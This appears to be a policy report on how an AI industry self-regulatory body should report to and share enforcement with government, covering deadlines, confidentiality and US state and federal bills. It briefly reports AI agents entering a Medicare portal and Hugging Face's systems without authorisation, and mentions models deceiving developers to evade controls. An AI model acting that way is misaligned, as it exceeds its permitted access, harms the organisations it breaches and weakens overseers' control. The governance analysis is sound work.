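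American banks have the lowest trigger. They must file a suspicious-activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves the proceeds of crime. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, more than officials can study closely. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group that wants lighter rules, a median of about 4 per cent of banks' reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement, though a report can be useful without follow-up. A body with five or six members would not produce so many reports, so an AI referral duty could have a low trigger.

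### How soon, to whom and with what

A bank normally has 30 days to report suspicious facts after first detecting them, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. If the crime is still going on, it must also telephone the authorities immediately. A 30-day deadline suits a completed fraud, because investigators can follow the money later, but it is much less suitable when an AI agent is loose in somebody else's network. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would serve both urgent response and later investigation, since the people who need to stop the damage rarely need to know its cause first.

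A fast reporting deadline helps only if someone reads the notice promptly. When OpenAI finally told the Australian government about the Medicare portal, it wrote to a generic email address that officials checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A notice sent there could go unread for almost 24 hours. The body and the agency should each name a duty officer whom the other can phone at night. The recipient must also be able to act on the notice. CAISI understands the models but cannot penalise anyone, so it would need a way to pass any referral sent only to it on to an agency that can.

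FERC sensibly requires only a short report, which must give the company's name, the standard at issue, the date, and a contact who knows about the matter. An AI referral would also need to identify the model, the systems it reached, and whether the model was still running. It should include any reason to think that other developers have the same fault, so that the agency can warn them. It should leave out technical details that would help someone repeat an attack, at least until the agency has a secure way to receive them.

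### Keeping a referral confidential

FERC keeps an alleged violation confidential until NERC files a penalty, the utility admits the violation or the parties settle. If the case concerns a cybersecurity incident, even the outcome stays confidential unless FERC decides otherwise. Confidentiality protects a utility from publicity over an accusation that may prove wrong, while FERC still knows about the accusation.

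Banks face a stricter rule that bars them from telling a customer they have filed a report, since a warned suspect could move the money. An AI body would need a similar ban when it suspected a developer of hiding evidence. The ban would not make sense for every referral, because the developer is usually the only one who can shut the model down, so the body has to speak to it at once.

Keeping the body's reports confidential from the public is a separate problem, because American citizens can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. The leading case comes from the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations wrote reports on the causes of events at nuclear plants, based partly on candid interviews with plant staff, and circulated them to its members. It also gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the Commission did not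 release them without the Institute's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, asked the Commission for the reports.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and the court held that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. Information the government had compelled had to meet a stricter test, for instance that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The majority reasoned that companies would stop volunteering reports if the government published them.

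The campaigners objected that an agency could now help an industry keep secrets by requesting documents it had the power to demand. The majority replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented. The objection has force for AI, since a voluntary body and a friendly agency might both prefer an informal arrangement to a legal duty. But the choice between voluntary and compulsory reports matters less since *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which the Supreme Court dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm and looked mainly at whether the owner keeps the information private. A compulsory AI referral could therefore probably stay confidential too, and Congress could remove the doubt by writing an exemption into the law.

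The dispute in Critical Mass was over whether the public could have reports that the Commission already had, so the case supports a narrower kind of secrecy than is sometimes claimed.

### The price of silence

FINRA's *How to Report Disclosure Events* explains that a broker that reports late to FINRA gets a mark on a timeliness report card. That may be enough for late paperwork, but not for a self-regulatory body that withholds evidence of a dangerous model from regulators.

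The grid rules deal with that case directly. The eCFR allows FERC to audit NERC's performance, fine NERC itself if it disobeys an order or fails to ensure compliance, and suspend or withdraw its status as the industry's regulator. FERC would be reluctant to withdraw that status because it would have to find a replacement, so the fines and audits probably matter more from day to day.

A customer cannot successfully sue a bank for reporting him, and a bank that fails to report suspicious transactions can face large penalties. In 2024 the Treasury's financial crime unit fined TD Bank $1.3 billion, partly because it had not reported thousands of them. An industry body would need the same protection from lawsuits. Without it, a developer whose launch collapsed after a mistaken referral could sue for more money than the body had, and the body's lawyers would advise it not to report anything until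 it was certain.

### What AI laws require so far

According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to report specified critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes a similar duty. In the European Union, companies can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The table also includes two proposals that are not yet law.

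| Rule | Who reports | What sets it off | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | A serious incident | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm |
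| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators | An "imminent enumerated risk" | 72 hours |
| Australia's planned standards | Frontier developers | Incidents, not yet defined | "Rapidly" |

How strict these deadlines are depends largely on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, a developer has to report losing control of a model, or having one stolen, only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare portal would be hard to fit into any of these categories. California's governor seems to have noticed the gap. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that in September he ordered officials to recommend, by 16 November, whether incident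 reports should cover loss of control more widely.

None of the laws in the table places a duty on an industry body. California comes closest with another law, SB 813, under which the state will designate private "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. Each must send the state an annual report on its methods, governance and funding. Mondaq mentions no duty to tell the state when one of these organisations suspects a developer of a breach. It does mention that the state can refer an organisation to the Attorney General for misconduct, so California has planned more carefully for misconduct by these organisations than for what they find. An early version of the bill went further towards self-regulation, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The Attorney General would have designated private regulatory organisations that could withdraw a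 model's certification, but these too would have reported to the state only once a year.

Anthropic's draft bill offers a better precedent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review developers regularly, and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. Congress could put the same duty on an industry body with a small change of wording. But the duty covers only imminent risks, so an evaluator who learned that a developer had falsified a test would not have to report it within 72 hours unless the falsehood also created such a risk. The bill is an early draft that Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress, so the wording may well change.

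Under Google's plan for FARO, a developer could plan its corrections before the auditor finished the report. A serious breach might then appear in the report FARO receives only as a problem already solved, or not appear at all. Google supports incident reporting in general but does not propose requiring FARO to report suspected breaches to its supervising department.

The law on incident reporting may soon change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a federal frontier AI bill to expand incident reporting. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's AI regulation.

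### Two incidents against the clock

The Medicare breach happened on 18 June. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, relaying The Guardian, reports that OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in mid-September. The exact day in August is not public, so the table gives a range.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

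| Deadline | Medicare, from the breach | Medicare, from discovery | Hugging Face, from the start of the attack | Hugging Face, from OpenAI's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 19 June | 2 August to 1 September | 12 July | 21 July |
| 72 hours | 21 June | 4 August to 3 September | 14 July | 23 July |
| 15 days | 3 July | 16 August to 15 September | 26 July | 4 August |
| 30 days | 18 July | 31 August to 30 September | 10 August | 19 August |

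In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have missed the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines even if it had discovered the breach on the last day of August. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if it had discovered the breach in the last week of August. A 30-day deadline, like the one for brokers, might have allowed the whole delay after discovery.

The larger delay was in discovering the breach, which took OpenAI at least 44 days. Every deadline in the table that runs from the breach would have expired before the company knew about it. Shortening a deadline from 72 hours to 24 would have gained two days, while finding the breach on the day it happened would have gained at least six weeks. A deadline that runs from actual knowledge may even reward a company for not looking, so FINRA's "should have known" standard is worth copying. Under that standard, the deadline should already be running for a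 company that has logs of an agent entering a government system but has not searched them.

Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm before OpenAI knew of its own part in the attack. If an industry body had existed on 16 July, it could have asked every member that day to search its logs for the attack. OpenAI took four days to discover its part, and the request might have shortened that time. It would also have made it hard for any member to claim later that it had no reason to suspect itself.

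The Australian prime minister said the Medicare breach had only minor direct effects. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* also quotes him as saying that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. He is right to judge the delay separately from the damage, because nobody could be sure in August how much harm the agent had done.

### Would referral destroy candour?

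Opponents of a broad referral duty argue that developers would tell the body less if it passed everything to the government, so the government would learn less too. Brokers made a version of this argument before FINRA's Rule 4530 took effect. InvestmentNews' *New Finra reporting rule alarms B-Ds* (2011) reported fears that firms would expose themselves to enforcement by reporting their own violations. The fears were reasonable, since FINRA openly uses the reports to decide whom to investigate.

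Aviation provides some of the best evidence for the argument. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which took over the programme the following year, removes names from the reports before sharing them. Pilots who report an inadvertent violation within ten days can avoid a penalty if it involved no crime or accident and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. The programme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. In another type of programme, staff report to a committee of the airline, the union and the FAA, which usually prescribes training instead of punishment.

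In 2001 Denmark promised air traffic controllers that nobody would punish them for mistakes they reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on aviation safety, describes a rise from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers are very unlikely to have made that many more mistakes, so they must have left many unreported before. The increase does not show how many accidents the reports prevented. Denmark also made it an offence not to report, so it was not relying on goodwill alone.

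Aviation also shows the danger of keeping safety information within one company. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misreading the same approach instructions. The crew reported the incident and United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to TWA.

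A referral can also fail because the recipient does nothing. The SEC's inspector general found in 2010 that SEC examiners in Fort Worth had suspected since 1997 that Allen Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. FINRA should still have pressed the SEC about Stanford's certificates after 2003. Another letter might have changed little, but it would have made it harder for the SEC to justify its inaction later.

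The earlier example of a fine can show when a firm would stop confessing. With a 30 per cent chance of getting caught, silence cost the firm an expected 90 and confession only 75. If the body refers every breach it learns of to an agency, the firm also faces a 10 per cent chance of a further fine of 400 for each breach referred. Referral adds an expected 40 to the cost of confession, raising it to 115. It adds only 12 to the cost of silence, raising it to 102, because the body refers a silent firm only if it discovers the breach. Silence is now cheaper than confession, so the firm keeps quiet.

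The body can restore the incentive to confess in two ways. If it adds 100 to the fine for a firm that concealed its breach, silence costs the firm 132 and confession is cheaper again. If the agency promises not to use a confession against the firm that made it, confession costs 75, still more than the 60 the firm gained. Denmark used both.

Australia may also limit how regulators can use compulsory disclosures. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a parliamentary committee's proposal to stop regulators from using some of them to impose penalties, though regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. A government review, by contrast, has recommended considering criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. Australia has promised to explore the protections, but Piper Alderman notes that its November announcement of the new rules did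 not mention them. It will be hard to prove that a regulator's evidence was independent once the regulator has read the company's own account.

Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the committee the company would support compulsory reporting. OpenAI, at least, has not claimed that such a rule would stop it from sharing information. But Kwon was apologising for the Medicare breach at the time, so he could hardly have opposed the rule, and OpenAI might not support a duty on examiners to report the company's mistakes.

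On this evidence, candour depends mostly on what happens to people who confess, and it doesn't require withholding information about faults from the government. The case for withholding a company's name is strongest when the mistake is minor and honest, because the agency needs to know about the fault but has little use for the name. That case is much weaker once people outside the company are in danger.

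### A tiered duty

The body's duty to report could increase with the danger. The deadlines below run from when the body knew or should have known the facts. Members would have to give the body the same information on the same timetable, and would still have to file any incident report the law requires.

| Tier | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Reason to suspect that a model is causing or about to cause serious harm, or has entered outsiders' systems | 24 hours | The supervising agency and whoever is in danger | A short notice once it is safe |
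| Serious | Credible evidence of a serious breach, or the start of a formal investigation | 72 hours for a notice, 15 days for a full report | The supervising agency | The outcome only |
| Minor | A small breach that the developer has repaired | Every quarter | The supervising agency, without names | Totals |

A company that promptly reported its own honest mistake would get the limited protection the Australian committee proposed, but hiding such a mistake would lead to a heavier penalty.

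Under the urgent tier, Australia would have learned of the Medicare case between nine days and about six weeks sooner, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. The tier would have required a notice to the Australian government as well as to an American agency, whereas a purely domestic law might require only the American one. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and the body would have had to report by 21 July. Neither notice would have prevented the original break-in.

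The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have fallen into the serious tier. Once the body opened an investigation into the missing safeguards, it would have had three days to tell the agency. The agency would then have known that the model was on sale while the developer and its critics disagreed about what the rules required, and it would not have needed to decide who was right.

None of these tiers would have covered the problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The nuclear Institute gave the plant its worst rating in December 1985 for bad management, which was neither an incident nor a breach of a specific rule. The serious tier should therefore also cover any developer that receives the body's worst rating or refuses to correct a major weakness. Under that rule, the Commission would have heard about Peach Bottom's rating that December. It was worried enough to fine the company by the following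 June, so the referral would have saved perhaps six months.

The Nasdaq case is harder to fix. A body that does not want to find a breach can avoid suspecting one, and it can call a serious breach minor. The agency would therefore need to see the underlying records. Federal regulations (eCFR) already give FERC continuous, non-public access to three NERC databases, which cover the availability of power lines and generators and faults in protective equipment. An AI agency could have the same access to the body's register of complaints and incident notices, and could check from time to time whether the body had put them in the right tier.

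SAFA could adopt only part of this. According to 李, the companies intend it to write rules on how developers report incidents, so it could decide what a notice must contain and when it is due before any law requires one. Its members could also agree by contract to let it contact the government and not to sue it for doing so. But without a supervising agency, SAFA would have to choose where to send each referral, and no public authority could punish it for deciding not to send one.

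## How should enforcement be divided between the body and the state?

A voluntary body such as SAFA can ask a member to repair a fault, but a public authority can force it to. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, is the best-known account of how to combine persuasion with force. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, a regulator persuades firms to comply, and most cases end there. A firm that refuses gets a warning, then a fine, and at the top it loses its licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off.

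The regulator starts with persuasion because it cannot tell at first why a firm broke a rule. Some firms want to comply, and punishing them for an honest mistake makes them defensive. Others comply only when it benefits them, and they will exploit a regulator that trusts them. The regulator escalates to heavier penalties only when a firm ignores persuasion.

Whether an agency can persuade a calculating firm depends on what the firm expects to happen if it refuses. Suppose, hypothetically, that a repair would cost a developer 60 and having its model suspended would cost it 1,000. The developer should agree to the repair if it thinks the chance of suspension is above 6 per cent. If the agency could only impose a fine of 100, the chance would have to be above 60 per cent. An agency with severe powers can therefore rely more on persuasion. But a sanction can be too severe to be credible. If a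 ban would cost the developer 10,000 but the agency would impose it in only one case out of 200, the expected cost is 50, which is less than the cost of the repair, and the developer refuses, so the agency needs moderate sanctions as well as drastic ones.

Peach Bottom fits the theory well, since the nuclear Institute's persuasion worked better once the owner needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to restart.

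AI examiners would deal with the same few companies repeatedly, so they could reward cooperation and remember refusals, as the theory requires. But starting gently makes sense only if the first breach is survivable. If a developer is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, enforcement should begin near the top of the pyramid.

### A supervised body with an agency behind it

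In the regulation of American brokers and the electricity grid, the industry body normally acts first, but the agency can overrule it or act directly, subject to court review. A firm that followed the body's rules can cite this as evidence that it behaved reasonably, but the agency and the firm's customers can still sue it.

A second enforcer helped in the Nasdaq case, but two enforcers may each wait for the other to act, as FINRA and the SEC seem to have done with Allen Stanford. A statute could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to decide whether to take over if the body has not opened a case within, for example, 30 days of receiving credible evidence.

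### Private rules that protect a firm in court

Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, an industry group can submit guidelines for children's websites to the FTC. If the FTC approves them, a website that follows them counts as complying with the federal privacy rule. The group checks and disciplines its members first. The FTC can still sue a member that breaks the guidelines, though it considers any discipline the group has imposed. It can also withdraw its approval.

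The protection is hard to justify if the group doesn't do its job. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which ran one of the approved programmes, of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised to make on websites of all kinds. TRUSTe paid $200,000. Another programme, Aristotle, left the approved list in 2021 after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly.

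California considered a larger reward in SB 813 but dropped it. Suppose a certified model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and injured patients sue the developer. According to the bill's history on CalMatters, certification was at first an affirmative defence, so the developer could defeat the claim by proving that an approved private organisation had certified the model. A later version created a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the patients proved otherwise. The law the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither provision. Under it, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so a jury can weigh it with the other evidence.

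The final version is better for victims because a developer cannot gain near-immunity by paying an auditor. But it gives developers less reason to take part, and the law does not require anyone to hire an auditor. The state has until 2028 to write the criteria for approving auditors. A better compromise might keep the presumption when a public agency actively supervises the certifier, but cancel it if the developer hid relevant facts.

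### The European code

The European Union has no industry body between the developers and the state. Independent experts drafted its Code of Practice with advice from companies and other groups, and the European Commission approved it. Developers can choose whether to sign, but the AI Act binds them either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show this by other means. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

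The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act, subject to review by the EU's courts. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets a fine, it has to consider the developer's commitments under the code of practice. It can also restrict or recall a model.

Resignation is therefore a much weaker threat than it would be in SAFA. A developer that abandoned the code would still have all of its legal duties, and would lose a convenient way of showing that it complies with them.

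### Suing over a broken promise

The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers, even if no industry body exists. It investigates, then either settles or brings a case before a judge. A developer that kept its promises has a good defence, however weak the promises were.

This power could help with ambiguous safety frameworks. Under the FTC's deception policy, a company is responsible for a false impression if its words have two reasonable meanings and one of them is untrue. OpenAI admitted that its framework was ambiguous, but that would not have been a complete defense to a deception charge over GPT-5.3-Codex. The FTC would still have had to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is harder for a safeguard against sabotage inside OpenAI than for one that protects users.

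The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and in 2019 paid $5 billion for violating it. An AI developer could replace several generations of models in seven years. Companies can also protect themselves from lawsuits over broken promises by promising less, so these lawsuits work best alongside a law that requires certain promises.

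### Licensed evaluators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments create a market in regulation. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one but could choose which. Competition should encourage the regulators to find better and cheaper methods. It could also encourage them to be lenient, so the government would have to check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

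Illinois has adopted a simpler version. In July it became the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the developer sends the Attorney General a redacted report and, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, has discretion over what to remove to protect trade secrets or security, so the Attorney General may not see the evidence of a violation.

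The closest federal equivalent to Hadfield and Clark's market is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create two levels of outside scrutiny. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would have to follow its own safety framework and hire an auditor to check each year that it did. A developer that had spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also need an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough.

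The evaluator would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, unlike the auditors in Google's FARO plan. Safeguards would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test would allow more useful models to be more dangerous, and a private evaluator would have to make what is largely a political judgement.

The government would keep the power to punish. An evaluator could refer violations to the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting 30 days would cost a developer at most $30 million, or 0.3 per cent of the spending that puts a developer in the top tier. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.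 According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional suspension would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a model on these grounds, which would rule out some of the improvised interventions of 2026.

The bill leaves a gap between the daily penalties and the emergency power. It lists penalties for an evaluated developer that refuses access, fails to answer a report or lies in its answer, but not for one that openly declines to make the recommended improvements. Such a developer could keep selling its model unless the danger was imminent or the developer had also broken its own framework. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might close part of the gap.

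Evaluators would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Their main worry would be losing their licence. The government would have to revoke it if a model they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair. An evaluator might therefore protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness. ARI would give evaluators some protection from lawsuits while government examiners were checking the same things, but would reduce it once the public depended on the evaluators alone.

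CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supported the bill's audits in September. Politico reported that in November Trahan was adding audits of recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes (Lau and colleagues).

| Arrangement | Who acts first | Who can override | What compliance earns in court |
|---|---|---|---|
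| Supervised body | The body | The agency, then the courts | Useful evidence, but no immunity |
| Children's privacy programmes | The programme | The FTC | Counts as complying with the federal rule |
| California, SB 813 | An auditor, if the developer hires one | A court, which need not accept the audit | Evidence that a court may weigh |
| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission | The EU's courts | A recognised way to show compliance |
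| Deception law | The FTC | The courts | A defence to the charge of deception |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The auditor | The state Attorney General, through the courts | Protection from state penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | The auditor or licensed evaluator | The Commerce Department and attorneys general, then the courts | Protection from most federal penalties, but not from ordinary lawsuits |

### The case for a direct regulator

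In every arrangement in the table, a developer can release a model unless somebody intervenes. In aviation, by contrast, a manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell a new type of aircraft. The difference matters most when tests can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would leave such a model on sale, because the Secretary has to justify a suspension, while a full aviation-style system would keep it off the market. AI testing is still so immature that many important cases could be inconclusive, and fining a developer after a catastrophe would not undo the harm.

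Amodei used aviation regulation as his example, but Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker. Baker Botts explains that, under the bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further than Amodei. Under her plan, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. Charters would last ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.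 The plan has a clear advantage, since a company could not escape enforcement by resigning. But a vote in Congress on each large company would invite political favours, and the plan does not yet define an "AI company".

Government agencies can do skilled technical work. Thomas's point about engineers' pay is serious, but the British government's testers still got past OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Industry bodies are also not always quick, as the long wait for the grid's cold-weather standards showed. Both cases weaken the usual reply that an industry body could hire good engineers and update its rules faster than a government agency.

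A direct regulator can also depend too heavily on the industry. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not fully explain a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. But the agency grounded the aircraft in the United States three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months. An AI regulator could similarly rely on industry expertise while keeping the power to stop a model.

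ARI has the most practical plan for building up such a regulator. Government examiners would do all the work at first. Private evaluators would join them once enough good ones existed, and could later take over most routine checks of whether developers followed their frameworks. The government would always judge whether those frameworks were adequate. ARI expects the government to have enough expertise but perhaps too few people to examine everything. A staff shortage would be a better reason for using private examiners than for letting an industry body make the final decisions.

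### One breach, several punishments

Several enforcers might each punish a developer for the same mistake. American law often allows this. In *Jones v. SEC* (1997), a federal appeals court let the SEC punish a broker whom the NASD had already disciplined for the same conduct.

Suppose the industry body thinks a breach deserves a fine of 200, a state thinks 250 and the federal agency thinks 300. If each imposes its full fine, the developer pays 750. If each deducts what the developer has already paid, the total is 300, and a lenient fine from the body does not prevent the agency from imposing a heavier penalty. Since 2018, the Justice Department has encouraged its lawyers to coordinate with other authorities and consider the penalties they impose.

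Under the FRONTIER Act, if the US Attorney General sued a developer, participating states could not start or continue their own suits under the Act over the same violations while the federal case lasted. The states could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution on the merits. A federal administration sympathetic to the developer could therefore sue first and settle on lenient terms, which might block the states permanently.

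When a developer reports its own violation to one authority, other authorities must also give it credit, or developers will keep quiet. The supervising agency should publish in advance how much it will reduce penalties for self-reporting, and other authorities should honour that reduction unless the developer left out important facts. Under ARI's plan, the government would never penalise a developer just for making a truthful disclosure, though it could still punish the conduct disclosed.

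### Which state laws would survive?

Companies complain that they may have to follow 50 different sets of state rules, but so far the problem is smaller for frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Levi and colleagues instead describe them as part of a growing patchwork.

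The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. This could leave some developers with less oversight. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit under Illinois law, but would fall below the federal threshold for one. If the federal law overrode the Illinois law, the company would no longer need an audit.

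Trahan's November version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. ARI similarly proposes that following a federal rule should satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well.

Illinois has already planned for a federal law. According to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a developer that meets designated federal requirements will count as complying with the state's law. Breaking those requirements will violate state law, so Illinois could act even if federal officials chose not to. This arrangement avoids duplicate rules and keeps a second enforcer, unless Congress abolishes it.

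### Does self-regulation postpone legislation?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz used experiments to test whether companies' voluntary environmental measures reduce support for government regulation. Voters, activists and government officials all became less eager for strict regulation when told about even fairly modest measures, and the effect was largest when every company in the industry took part. The experiments measured people's preferences and did not test whether governments passed fewer laws.

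The history of online privacy suggests that waiting for self-regulation can also affect whether laws are passed. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect children's privacy online and used private programmes to help enforce it. For adults, the FTC advised Congress in 1999 to give self-regulation more time. A year later it found that only 20 per cent of a random sample of commercial websites followed all four of its basic privacy principles, and asked for a law. The FTC's next chairman withdrew the request in 2001, and Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. The early wait contributed to this, as did opposition from companies and disagreements about state law.

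Tobacco is a more cynical example. In 1964 the FTC moved to require health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. The industry adopted its own advertising code, with fines of up to $100,000, and lobbied Congress. In 1965 Congress passed a law that required a mild warning on packets but barred the FTC and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969. The industry would probably have lobbied just as hard without a code, but the code gave sympathetic politicians an argument for waiting.

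Self-regulation can also prepare the way for legislation, as the grid's voluntary rules did. California passed SB 813 while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing SAFA, so the companies' plans have not stopped American states from legislating. The greater risk is that members of Congress could cite SAFA as a reason to override state laws without replacing them. Congress could guard against this by refusing to override any state rule until an equivalent federal rule was in force.

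### What the new Congress may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If every member voted, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a presidential veto. President Trump has called for a single federal standard, but Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

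A broad override of state law now looks less likely. It was already unpopular in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A compromise based on audits and incident reports seems more plausible than Jayapal's charters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

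The new majorities can affect self-regulation without passing laws. Their committees can subpoena companies' records and question executives about safety promises, which would give SAFA's members more reason to keep those promises. Democrats also gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. State consumer-protection laws generally allow attorneys general to sue over deception, so the new officeholders could act against a developer's broken promises without waiting for Congress or the FTC.

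## Who would control the body?

Congress could give an industry body wide powers to examine and punish developers and still leave it under the developers' control. Who controls the body depends mostly on who sits on its board, who pays for its work, whom it hires, and which developers count as "frontier". Getting three of these right may not be enough, because a board with an independent majority can do little if most of the body's money comes from one company, or if its examiners hope to work there.

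### Who sits on the board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent connection with one.

That test would be harder to apply to AI. People who understand frontier models often have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or rely on one for research funding. If the test were strict enough to exclude them, public governors would have to rely on the industry's explanations, but loosening it would give public seats to people with ties to the industry.

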